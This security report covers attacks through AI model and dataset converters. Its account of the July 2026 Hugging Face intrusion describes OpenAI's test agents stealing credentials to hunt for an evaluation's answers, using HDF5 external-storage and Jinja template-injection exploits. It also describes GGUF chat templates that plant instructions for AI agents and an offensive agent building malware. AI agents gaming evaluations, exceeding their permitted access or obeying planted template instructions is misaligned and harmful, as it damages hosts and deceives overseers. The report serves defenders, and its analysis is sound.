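Casey and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face may have released a repaired version around 27 March 2024, about five weeks after HiddenLayer's post. They base this on a spike of 131 conversions in their sample that day, but acknowledge that they have no concrete evidence for it. The spike is weak support because Hugging Face's staff accepted the bot's requests much more often than other developers did, so a few staff members working through a batch of repositories could also have caused it.

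The service was still running in March 2026. Hugging Face's *safetensors/convert* shows that an employee had updated `convert.py` about two months earlier, but not what changed. The bot's profile page, Hugging Face's *Safetensors convertbot*, displayed an unlabeled number, 51,307, in June 2026. If it counts the same activity as HiddenLayer's figure, the bot had made about 8,650 more contributions by then.

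By March 2026, `convert.py` loaded PyTorch files in restricted mode, as the auditors had recommended in 2023. This blocks the straightforward attack that HiddenLayer demonstrated. The size check still ran after the load, which is harmless as long as the loader prevents code in the file from running.

Hugging Face's web application still read the bot's token from an environment variable and ran the converter in the same program. HiddenLayer had objected to running untrusted code, even in a sandbox, inside an application that performed an important service for other users. An attacker who got around the restricted loader could again reach the token. A separate program for opening pull requests could have kept the token away from the code that reads strangers' files.

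## The July 2026 intrusion through Hugging Face's dataset converter

In July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face's production systems through a service that converts datasets, not models. The case matters for model converters because the service had the same basic weakness as the one HiddenLayer examined in 2024. Both opened strangers' files in a program that also held valuable credentials. HiddenLayer left the credentials alone, but the attackers took the ones they found and used them to reach other parts of Hugging Face's systems.

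The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation. They reached the internet and looked for the evaluation's answers on Hugging Face.

### How the service read a dataset

Hugging Face lets visitors see the first rows of a dataset without downloading it. Uploaders use many file formats, so programs called workers read the files and convert them into rows that the website can display. A dataset can include a configuration that specifies which files the worker should load and how to read them.

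The agents exploited two flaws in the loader that follows this configuration. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described both as ways to run code. The company published a fuller technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the first flaw only let the agents read files, but this gave them the worker's secrets.

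### Reading the server's own files through HDF5

An HDF5 file normally contains both a description of each array and the array's numbers. But HDF5 also has a feature called external raw storage, which lets the description give the name of another file, a starting position and a length. If the toy tensor `embedding` were stored this way, the HDF5 library would open that other file and read the tensor's 16 bytes from there.

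ONNX also lets a model keep its weights in other files, but it is meant to confine them to the model's folder. HDF5 accepts any path that the program reading the file has permission to open.

The agents uploaded valid HDF5 files whose arrays pointed to files on Hugging Face's server. One of those server files was a Linux system file listing the worker's environment variables, which included passwords and access tokens. The worker read this file as if it were the dataset's numbers and returned the contents as rows, from which the agents could recover the original text.

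According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent uploaded the file at 04:35 UTC on 11 July, and a worker returned its own environment variables three minutes later. By 05:04 the agents were sharing the stolen credentials with each other, but they had not yet run any code on Hugging Face's computers.

They also obtained the worker's source code this way. It may have helped them find the second flaw, which was in the same loader.

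### A template where a number should be

The second flaw involved fsspec, a Python library for reading files from many kinds of storage. It can read a list of references to pieces of other files and present those pieces as one collection. Each reference gives a location, a starting position and a length.

Such a list can be long and repetitive, so the format allows templates in Jinja, the language GGUF files use for chat templates. For instance, `{{ i * 1000 }}` can produce the starting positions 0, 1,000, 2,000 and so on, one for each value of `i`. Jinja has to evaluate the expression to get each number.

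Callahan (2026), in *The Hugging Face Breach Was Not a Prompt Injection Problem*, reports that the agents put their own Jinja template in the field for the starting position. The loader did not use Jinja's sandboxed mode, so the template could reach Python's internal functions and, through them, run commands on the worker. The llama-cpp-python library had also processed chat templates without the sandbox.

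According to OpenAI, an agent first confirmed, without running a command, that this route could run one. The first command ran at 16:07 on 11 July, about eleven and a half hours after the worker had returned its secrets.

### Why the allowlist did not help

Hugging Face's loader could download data only from web addresses on an allowlist. This was a reasonable defence against a common attack in which a stranger gives a server an address that only the server can reach. On cloud servers, the usual target is the metadata service, an internal address where programs get temporary credentials for the machine they run on.

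The allowlist worked against that attack. The security company Elastic notes that the agents tried to make the loader contact the metadata service and failed. They then switched to attacks that did not require the loader to download anything. The HDF5 library opened a path on the local disk, and Jinja evaluated text that the worker had already loaded, so there was no web address for the allowlist to check.

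The HDF5 path was also inside a binary file, so a check that looked only at the dataset's configuration would have missed it.

Once the agents could run code, the allowlist no longer restricted their web requests, because it was a check within the loader and their code could make requests without using the loader. OpenAI reports that a script the agents installed on the workers collected temporary credentials from the metadata service, the same kind of target the allowlist had protected earlier. A block in the network would have applied to any program on the workers.

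A firewall that let workers contact only Hugging Face's own site would probably have allowed the agents' traffic, because their script fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face and uploaded the results there. A firewall around a model converter would have a similar gap, because the converter needs to contact the site to download the original model and publish the new one.

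### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face runs its workers with Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across a cluster of machines called nodes. The programs run in containers, which are grouped into pods. A program in a pod should have little access to its node and even less to the rest of the cluster, but the stolen credentials let the agents get past these limits.

The times below are from OpenAI's report.

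| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A worker returns its environment variables |
| 11 July, 15:04 | A different HDF5 technique returns a piece of a worker's heap |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The agents run their first command on a worker |
| 11 July, 20:18 | They extract a key to the company's private network |
| Around midnight | A stolen credential gives them an administrator's view of a cluster, without the power to change it |
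| 13 July, 00:50 | They download private source code |

The agents ran code on 41 workers, gained full control of at least one production node and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one private repository and opened a draft pull request, which nobody merged. They went from their first command on one worker to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

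The two loader flaws only partly explain how the agents got so far. In a passage reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company also blames exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. The same flaws would have led to far less damage if the worker had held only a short-lived credential for reading one dataset.

Hugging Face recovered records of the agents' actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Its replay page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives a total of 17,613 actions, with the most on 11 July. The total includes activity on an outside computer that the agents used as a base. Hugging Face estimates that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems, which is consistent with OpenAI's date for the first file read.

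### What Hugging Face found untouched

Hugging Face concluded that the agents had accessed customer content in only five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the evaluation. It also found that the agents had read some operational records of searches. It reported no effect on other customers' models, datasets, hosted applications or packages, and found no tampering when it checked its own published packages and container images.

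That last finding matters most to people who download models from the site, because a tampered model or package could have spread the attack to their computers.

OpenAI's report is broadly consistent with this account. It describes the agents downloading private files from CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reading rows from other private or protected datasets that it does not name. These could all be among the five datasets, but they are hard to match without names, so the figure of five is based mainly on Hugging Face's own investigation.

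The agents were looking for test answers, and the credentials they stole could probably have given them access to much more. The small amount of customer content involved therefore does not show that Hugging Face's defences protected the rest. An attacker who wanted to alter popular models might have used the credentials differently.

### The repairs

Hugging Face closed both routes through the loader, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on which pods its clusters would accept. The agents had spread through the clusters over a weekend, and Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes on any day.

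Callahan adds that the company cut off its pods' access to the metadata service and issued separate credentials to replace one that worked across several clusters. These changes would limit the damage from an undiscovered loader flaw, so they are arguably more valuable than the repairs to the loader.

Heber (2026) explains in *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* that Hugging Face fixed the HDF5 flaw by changing how its dataset-processing software handles external references, and did not need a new version of the HDF5 library.

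### Whether HDF5 was at fault

The HDF Group, which maintains HDF5, objected when a presentation at the Black Hat security conference called the first flaw "the HDF5 vulnerability". External raw storage has been a documented feature of HDF5 since its first release in November 1998, according to The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability*, and the library read the files as its designers intended.

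The HDF Group describes the incident as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without access to a resource tricks a program that has access into using it for them. The library can open only what the program calling it can open. By this account, Hugging Face was at fault for letting a stranger's file specify the path while the worker had access to secrets.

This is right about the file read, since a version of the library with every bug fixed would still have returned the worker's secrets. But a feature can be dangerous without being a bug, especially if programmers who use the library don't know about it. The HDF Group accepts some responsibility for this and is working on a setting for untrusted files that would block outside references by default where appropriate. Its *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* asks the maintainers of converters and other services whether they have any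 legitimate need for such references.

The HDF Group's statement that the incident involved no memory error in HDF5 is less certain. OpenAI later reported the separate technique in the table above, in which an HDF5 file made a worker read past the end of a block of heap memory and return the data there. OpenAI does not identify the faulty code, which could have been in the HDF5 library or in software that used it.

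A September audit by The HDF Group (2026) lists malformed files that reach memory-unsafe code in older releases of the library, and provisionally rates this finding "high". The audit does not connect the finding to the intrusion, but the finding is a good reason to keep a converter's copy of the library up to date, in addition to refusing external storage.

Only one of the audit's 14 findings is rated "critical". It describes a dataset service that followed external paths and returned local files, as Hugging Face's did. The HDF Group's *HDF5 beyond the file* stresses that the rating applies to services set up this way, not to HDF5 as a whole.

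### The same flaw in Keras models

Keras, which also stores model weights in HDF5, had the same file-reading flaw. Google published the flaw as CVE-2026-1669 on 11 February 2026, five months before the intrusion. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026) describes how a malicious weights file, or a `.keras` archive containing one, could make Keras fill a tensor with bytes from any file it had permission to read.

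A converter could copy those bytes into the new model, as with the ONNX path flaws, and a hosted service that returned the file would give them to the attacker. Services that accept HDF5 checkpoints, as tensorvizion's converter does, therefore need to block references to outside files before loading the weights.

Keras's "safe mode" did not help because it covers only rebuilding objects, not reading weights, though a user could reasonably have assumed that it covered both. The HDF Group's audit also lists a different flaw in Keras's older HDF5 format that could let code in a model run even with safe mode on.

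OSV's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026) gives the Keras vulnerability a severity score of 7.5, on the assumption that the attack needs no action by a user, which suits an automatic converter. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026) uses a newer scoring system and gives 7.1, on the assumption that someone has to load the file, as a private user would.

The developers' first repair missed another HDF5 feature, the virtual dataset, which builds an array from pieces of arrays in other HDF5 files. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12480* (2026), published on 1 July, reports that Keras did not check for virtual datasets. The new flaw seems narrower than the original because a virtual dataset can take data only from other HDF5 files. An attacker could not use it to read an ordinary password file, but could copy the weights of a private model stored on the same computer.

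The records conflict on whether the original flaw affected Keras 3.13.1. The discrepancy no longer matters much, because the second flaw affected every version up to 3.13.2. Rapid7 lists 3.12.2 and 3.14.1 as the fixed versions.

OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) describes a related flaw in Hugging Face's Datasets library. When the library built a dataset from a folder of files, it did not properly check the filenames listed in the folder's metadata. A name that led outside the folder could make the library copy a private file into the dataset, which the user might then publish. The record, which appeared on 24 July, does not link the flaw to the intrusion.

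### How strong the evidence is

The main facts of the intrusion are well supported because Hugging Face and OpenAI both investigated it, starting from different evidence. Hugging Face had records from its own systems and recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside computer the agents had used. OpenAI found stolen credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

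HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* also provides some evidence from outside the two companies, based on more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories. But both companies had reputations to protect, and outsiders cannot easily check what Hugging Face says about private data.

The incident shows that an attacker can get from a malicious data file to a company's internal clusters in a real service. However, one case cannot show how often this happens, and the attack was on a dataset converter, not a model converter. GCVE's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026) records no known exploitation of the Keras flaw, but CISA made that assessment the day after the flaw became public.

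The attackers were also unusual because OpenAI had turned off some of its models' safeguards for the evaluation, and the agents could try thousands of approaches, most of which failed. Hugging Face believes a capable human could have found the same flaws. This is plausible, since the Keras advisory had already publicly described the HDF5 method and template injection is a well-known attack. But a human would probably have needed more time and might have given up when the allowlist blocked the first attempts.

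## What scans of public model repositories show

Scans of Hugging Face give a rough idea of how often a converter will process a dangerous file. Files in formats that can carry code are common there, but researchers have found very few deliberately malicious ones.

### How common the unsafe formats are

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) examined the 4,023 most downloaded model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2024. Of the 22,834 model files in these repositories, 9,368 were in the Safetensors format and the other 13,466 (59%) were in formats the researchers classed as unsafe.

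The researchers give a 2% margin of error, but it doesn't apply to the site as a whole because they chose repositories by popularity. They also counted NumPy and ONNX files as unsafe, although NumPy doesn't load pickled objects by default and an ordinary ONNX file has no instruction to run Python code.

To test whether they could plant code in the files, the researchers then added a harmless command to copies of 10,528 files and loaded each copy. The command was meant to create a text file containing the word "HACKED", and it did so in 10,096 cases (96%). Missing software libraries caused most of the failures.

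This shows that an attacker can easily turn a normal pickle file into a malicious one. The result for the 1,901 ONNX files means much less, because loading them did not run anything. The researchers had stored the command as text in the model's metadata, and their own script then read and ran it. The PyTorch results also no longer apply to anyone who uses PyTorch 2.6 or later with its restricted default.

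The later safetensors study by Casey and colleagues followed older models over time. The researchers started with 996,939 repositories listed in August 2024 and kept 1,032 that predated the release of safetensors, contained a model file and had changed in 2024. PyTorch's pickle-based format was the most common in every year from 2019 to 2024, but its numbers fell as safetensors spread from 2023. HDF5 also declined, as did ONNX after a brief rise in 2022.

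The sample excludes every model created after safetensors came out, so it probably understates how common safetensors is among new models. But it is suitable for studying the files that converters process, because old models are the ones that people still need to convert from pickle.

Until November 2023, nearly all the switches to safetensors in the sample came from Hugging Face's conversion bot. Developers then began to add more safetensors files themselves. They also merged more of the bot's pull requests, 30.6% in 2024 compared with 12.7% in 2023. Across the whole site, the bot had converted models from 35,094 repositories, so it had opened at least that many strangers' checkpoints, most of them before the earliest date it is known to have used PyTorch's restricted loader.

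The researchers also read 418 discussions about safetensors on Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face. Many developers wanted to know how to load the files or fix errors. Some worried about pickle, but a developer discussing one of the bot's requests argued that the main benefit of safetensors was faster loading.

Some models gave poorer results after conversion. A plausible cause is a mistake by the converter, for instance with weights that two layers share, which PyTorch and safetensors handle differently. The study raises the possibility that the format itself damages the weights, but this seems less likely because safetensors stores the numbers unchanged. Converter mistakes also affect security, because an owner who distrusts the new file has a good reason to keep the pickle.

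### Malicious pickle files in the 2024 study

To look for real attacks, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli loaded 12,973 model files in an isolated container and recorded what each one did. Their tracer flagged 86 files for actions such as opening a network connection or starting a program. After checking these by hand, they judged 14 to be malicious, or about one in every 930 files loaded.

Nine of the 14 files opened a reverse shell, all using the same code with different addresses. Three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed "pwnd!". The researchers suspected that the people who wrote the milder files were only experimenting.

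They also examined a random sample of 383 files by hand and found nothing malicious. This is a weak check on the tracer because, at a rate of one malicious file in 930, a sample of that size would probably contain none.

### Five malicious GGUF repositories

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for a security project called Malspark (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them held GGUF files. Düzgün found five malicious repositories, about one in 45,000 of those with GGUF files.

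Two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, had published the five models and advertised them all as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning altered to refuse fewer requests. People who want such a model often have to get it from a stranger, because the original developer doesn't offer one.

The first hiding place was the space after the last tensor. A GGUF file's header and tensor descriptions determine where the weights end. In the toy checkpoint, the weights start at byte 128 and `embedding` ends at byte 176, followed by at most a few bytes of padding. llama.cpp would ignore anything after that. Mir2k hid an 11.47 MB Windows program there that could steal passwords, record the screen and let its operator control the computer remotely.

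One of Mir2k's files had half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed the program. In the other file, Mir2k had compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus software looks for. Neither model started the program when loaded.

The second hiding place was the chat template, which can add text to a conversation without showing it to the user. Mir2k's template added an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. If the user ran the command, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

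When a user's message contained "What is", the template in the timdedid models added a false system instruction to download and run a script. The models had no hidden program. The attack targeted AI agents with access to PowerShell, and would work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run the command.

Both templates worked on fully updated software without breaking out of the template engine, because they only produced text and relied on a person or an agent to act on it. JFrog, a software security company, has listed only one publicly known case in which loading a GGUF template could run code on the host, the llama-cpp-python flaw fixed in version 0.2.72.

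### Downloads and infections

The figure of more than 2,400 victims in the title of Düzgün's report is a count of downloads. The five repositories had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November, and Faisal gives a total of 2,807 for the following day.

Many of these downloads cannot have led to an infection in the way Mir2k intended. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) explains that Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and added the malicious ones only on 26 November. Copies downloaded before then contained the program but not the instruction that led users to run it. With a later copy, the user still had to be on Windows and run a strange command that appeared at the top of every answer. Nobody knows how many computers were infected.

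The number of affected users could be higher than the number of downloads, which Düzgün gives as the maximum, because one download can supply a whole company and the figure covers only Hugging Face. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the timdedid files still available from Ollama's library, where it had 173 downloads. By then, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories.

### What a conversion removes and what it copies

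Most converters build a new file from the parts of the old one that they can parse. They never read data after the last tensor, so it is lost, but they usually keep the chat template because the model needs it. The table is based on how the tools work and applies to their normal settings.

| Operation | Data after the last tensor | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or renaming a GGUF file | Stays | Stays |
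| Quantizing a GGUF file with llama.cpp | Lost | Stays |
| Rewriting a GGUF file with llama.cpp's metadata script | Lost | Stays unless the user replaces or removes it |
| Converting safetensors to GGUF | None, because the safetensors library rejects it | Moves from a separate file into the GGUF file |
| Converting PyTorch weights to safetensors | Lost | Stays in its separate file in the repository |

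Quantizing one of the timdedid models would leave the attack intact, since the template contains all of it. Quantizing a Mir2k model would remove the Windows program, but the model would still tell users to run the command.

That command could still be dangerous on the computer where the model was converted. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the command searches the user's folders for the largest GGUF file and extracts the program from it. The original is normally larger than the quantized copy, so a user who kept both could still start the program. Someone who downloaded only the quantized copy would not have the program.

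An attacker can also put a malicious template in a safetensors repository and wait for other people to convert the model to GGUF. *gguf-py : add support for chat template jinja files*, a change to llama.cpp's Python tools, added support for copying a separate template file into the GGUF file. The person who converts the model then publishes the attacker's template under their own name, probably without reading it.

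Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* set out to investigate a similar case, in which a correctly converted and widely shared GGUF file has a harmful template. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* notes that third parties redistribute many quantized models. It put the number of quantized models on Hugging Face at more than 180,000 in January 2026, about 88% of them in GGUF.

The template is readable text, so a person can check it before conversion. Debian's *gguf-new-metadata* documents options to replace the template or remove metadata while copying a file. A model can have more than one template, and llama.cpp's *convert : support models with multiple chat templates* describes how the converter stores the additional ones under separate names. A cleaning tool therefore has to check those as well as the default. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*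 reports that an attacker can make the repository's web page show a clean template, so the tool also has to read the templates in the file itself.

Conversion also makes malicious models harder to trace. KIberblick recognised the file on Ollama because its hash, a fingerprint calculated from all its bytes, matched one in Düzgün's report. A quantized copy would have a different hash even if its template were identical.

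### Malicious models published by an AI agent

Two days before the Malspark scan, JFrog found a Hugging Face account that was publishing models designed to steal passwords and access tokens. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent built for offensive hacking, had created, uploaded and tested the models. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

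The first model was a fake version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that contained three ways to run the attacker's code. Its settings pointed to Python files that would run if the user set `trust_remote_code=True`. It also had two malicious pickle files and a chat template designed to escape Jinja's sandbox. PyTorch's restricted default would block the pickles, and the sandbox in Transformers would block the template.

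The code ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after the upload. It collected the agent's secrets, including an API key and a database password, and published them on Hugging Face. This is how JFrog identified the agent.

About five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new name. It contained only settings and Python code, with no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face's scanner gave no warning. A converter could not have produced a working model without the weights, but one that allowed custom code would still have been exposed, because such code can run before the converter looks for the weights.

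Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day. Two held the models described above, nine were for testing how a program loads tokenizers, and two were for receiving stolen data. JFrog found the last two empty, so there is no known victim.

### What the scans could not count

In May 2026, a repository that imitated an OpenAI release reached more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Its malicious code was in an ordinary Python script, so a scan of GGUF files would not count it. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports on a large group of fake models that October, including a popular one that contained no neural network.

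*Canary*, an anonymous and undated audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24 malicious templates, or roughly one in 7,700 models. That is nearly six times the Malspark rate for the same format. *Canary* uses a broader definition that includes templates that suppress content or change the model's answers, which may explain some of the difference. It also reports no false positives, but this is hard to assess without knowing who checked the results.

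Scans also miss repositories that are no longer online or are not yet dangerous. The JFrog models were gone before Düzgün's scan began. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories, some named after models that had not yet been released, and could have filled them at any time.

None of these studies counted attacks on converters. A GGUF file made to exploit a memory error might have no suspicious template and no data after the last tensor, so a scan for those two things would miss it. An attacker could also publish a malicious model, submit it to a hosted converter and delete it within minutes. The July intrusion was a confirmed attack of a similar kind. Hugging Face learned of it from activity on its own systems and traced it to its dataset converter.

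## Why one working exploit can be enough

An attacker needs only one usable flaw in a converter, so its developers have to fix all of them. Suppose a converter has 100 such flaws and the developers have a 99% chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance that they fix all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one remains. How much this helps the attacker depends on how many flaws there are and on the consequences of a failed attempt.

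### A lone bug-hunter against a large team

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) illustrates the problem with a program about the size of Windows 2000 that has 1,000,000 bugs, each of which takes a tester a billion hours on average to find. Paddy, who wants to break into a British Army computer, tests the program for 1,000 hours a year in his spare time. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, a large staff and 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

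With that many bugs, a tester finds a new one about every 1,000 hours:

1,000,000 bugs ÷ 1,000,000,000 hours = 0.001 bugs per hour

After a year, Paddy has found one bug and Brian about 10,000. But Brian's 10,000 are only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that he has missed Paddy's.

Anderson's own figures for Brian are 100,000 bugs found and a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them, which would take about 100,000,000 hours of testing. One of the numbers must be a slip, and it makes Paddy's position look weaker than it is. Anderson also writes that Brian will have found Paddy's bug after ten years. On the corrected figures, Brian would have only about a 10% chance by then and would need 69 years for an even chance. Anderson later used the same bugs with consistent figures in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*.

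Anderson considered several ways to reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100 times as many hours, but Brian still finds only 1% of the dangerous bugs each year. A single repair, such as a better compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs. Developers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough that they could find nearly all its bugs. Anderson thought commercial pressure made this unlikely for operating systems, but it is more realistic for a program that reads only one file format.

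For example, suppose a file reader has 50 usable flaws, each of which takes 100,000 hours on average to find. An attacker who tests it for 1,000 hours has about a 39% chance of finding at least one. If the developers first run 300,000 hours of automated tests and fix what they find, only two or three flaws are likely to remain, and the attacker's chance falls to about 2.5%.

In *Security Engineering* (2020), Anderson asked whether real bugs are as independent and random as these models assume. If they are, and there are very many, removing one makes little difference to an attacker. But Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found in 2006 that reports of new vulnerabilities in the core of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, became less frequent over six years. Defenders can therefore make flaws scarcer, at least in code that does not change too quickly.

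### How small chances add up

Suppose each attempt to exploit a converter succeeds with probability p. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Attempts | Chance of success if p = 0.01 | Chance of success if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
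| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt will therefore probably succeed within 100 attempts.

### When attempts are not independent

Attempts to exploit the same software often succeed or fail together. Suppose an attacker sends one malicious file to 100 computers that run the same version of a converter with the same settings. If the file relies on an unrestricted pickle load, it will work on all of them or none. If the exploit has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is also 1%, rather than the 63% it would be if the attempts were independent. The attacker still compromises one computer on average, because there is a 1% chance of compromising all 100.

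Sending a failed file again usually gains nothing unless the exploit depends on luck, for instance on where the operating system places data in memory. In Tokarev and Itach's tests on llama.cpp's web server, one step of an exploit worked about once in 100 attempts, the same rate as in the example.

The attacker may also be looking for a flaw that does not exist. Suppose half of all converters have no usable flaw, and each attempt on any of the others has a 2% chance of success. The first attempt on a randomly chosen converter then has a 1% chance of success. After 100 different attempts on that converter, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 43%, and further attempts can never raise it above 50%.

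Attackers can learn from failed attempts and from other people's fixes. An error message may reveal how much of a file the converter processed before rejecting it. When llama.cpp's developers fixed one GGUF calculation and missed a similar one nearby, anyone who read the fix had a good idea of where to look next.

### When an attacker needs several exploits

A single flaw often isn't enough. A malicious model might have to defeat a restricted loader, escape from a sandbox and then get past a network block. If each layer fails 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

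0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

With only one such layer, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts. With three, the chance is about 10%.

That calculation is too optimistic if the layers share a weakness. If two of them depend on the same component and always fail together, p rises to 0.01. In the July 2026 intrusion, the agents found two flaws in one dataset loader, and the loader's list of permitted web addresses did not block either.

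An attacker also needs far fewer attempts if they can tell when each layer has failed, because they can keep the exploit that worked and move on to the next layer. If each of three layers takes ten attempts on average to beat, this attacker needs an average of 30 attempts, compared with 1,000 for one who has to beat all three at once.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that layered defences can stop a very capable attacker. They tested Mythos Preview, an AI model from their company, Anthropic, on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model found memory errors that an attacker could trigger over a network, but even after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them because of the kernel's other defences.

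The model did better when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four flaws to take full control, for instance by using one to get past address randomisation and another to overwrite the kernel's data. Carlini and colleagues expect defences to become much weaker if they only make an attack tedious, because AI models get through tedious work quickly. They expect hard barriers, such as preventing a program from running data as code, to remain useful.

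### When an attacker can be caught

The table above assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences. Now suppose the defender detects each failed attempt with probability d and can then stop the attacker for good. An attempt succeeds with probability p, and it fails without detection with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), in which case the attacker tries again. Adding up the chances of success on the first attempt, the second and so on gives:

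p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)) = p ÷ (p + d − pd)

With p = 0.01 and d = 0.1, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught is 0.01 ÷ 0.109, or about 9%. The attacker has no limit on attempts but will probably be caught long before one works. If the defender detects only one failure in 100, the attacker's chance rises to about 50%. Detection works especially well combined with layers. With three layers and d = 0.1, the attacker succeeds only about 1% of the time.

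However, an attacker who is caught often loses no more than an account. If they can return with a new identity each time, ten identities raise a 9% chance of success to about 62%. ThreatRoundup reported that the account behind the ARTEX agent's malicious models changed its name within about five hours.

Attackers can also improve an exploit before they use it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that an attacker may get only one attempt against a real target, so exploit buyers place a high value on reliability. Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a browser flaw whose public exploits had worked only some of the time. At p = 0.9, an attacker who faces a 10% detection rate has a 99% chance of succeeding before being caught.

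### Why converters suit an attacker

Many converters are open source, so an attacker can install the same version a service runs on their own machine and try different files until one works. Nobody can detect the attack until the attacker submits the finished file to the real service. HiddenLayer's researchers prepared their 2024 demonstration this way, using a local copy of Hugging Face's converter. Local testing is less useful if the live service has a sandbox or settings that the attacker cannot reproduce.

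Supporting many formats also gives an attacker more code to search for flaws. If each format's reader had a 5% chance of containing a usable flaw, a service that accepts ten formats would have about a 40% chance of being vulnerable. Because the attacker chooses the format, one flawed reader is enough, even if the other nine are secure.

A hosted converter also opens files automatically, so an attacker does not have to persuade anyone to open them. Even where an attacker does have to persuade someone, the downloads of the malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found suggest that this may not be hard.

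A successful attack is also unusually valuable because other people trust a converter's output. For example, the owners of some very popular models trusted Hugging Face's conversion bot.

### How AI changes the cost of an attempt

If each attempt costs c dollars and has probability p of succeeding, an attacker who can keep trying will spend about c ÷ p dollars on average to get one success. AI models can lower c and raise p.

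Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview 1,000 times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total. It found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash the system remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the total is a more realistic price for that flaw.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) takes "several dozen" findings to mean 24 to 48 and calculates a cost of at most $417 to $833 per finding. This doesn't include the work of checking whether a finding is real or of exploiting it.

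Of the programs in Anthropic's tests, FFmpeg, which reads and converts video files, is the most like a model converter. Several hundred runs cost about $10,000 and found several flaws, including one that was 16 years old. FFmpeg divides a video frame into slices and counts them with a 32-bit number, but it stored each slice's number in only 16 bits. In a frame with 65,536 slices, the last slice's number matched the value that meant "no slice", and the program wrote outside its memory. This flaw is much like the errors in GGUF readers. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

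Prices have fallen since then. The security company Xint reports in *The falling cost of a hack* that the publicly available models it tested could not find one critical browser flaw in May, but one model found it for $43 in July and another for about $4 in September. Xint sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, and one flaw is weak evidence of the average cost. Pesoli and colleagues also warn that finding a flaw already known to be there is a poor measure of how long an open-ended search would take.

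AI models have also become much better at building exploits. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved code execution with 21 of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. On ExploitGym, a test with 898 known flaws in many programs, it exploited 157 within two hours each, while Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, exploited 15.

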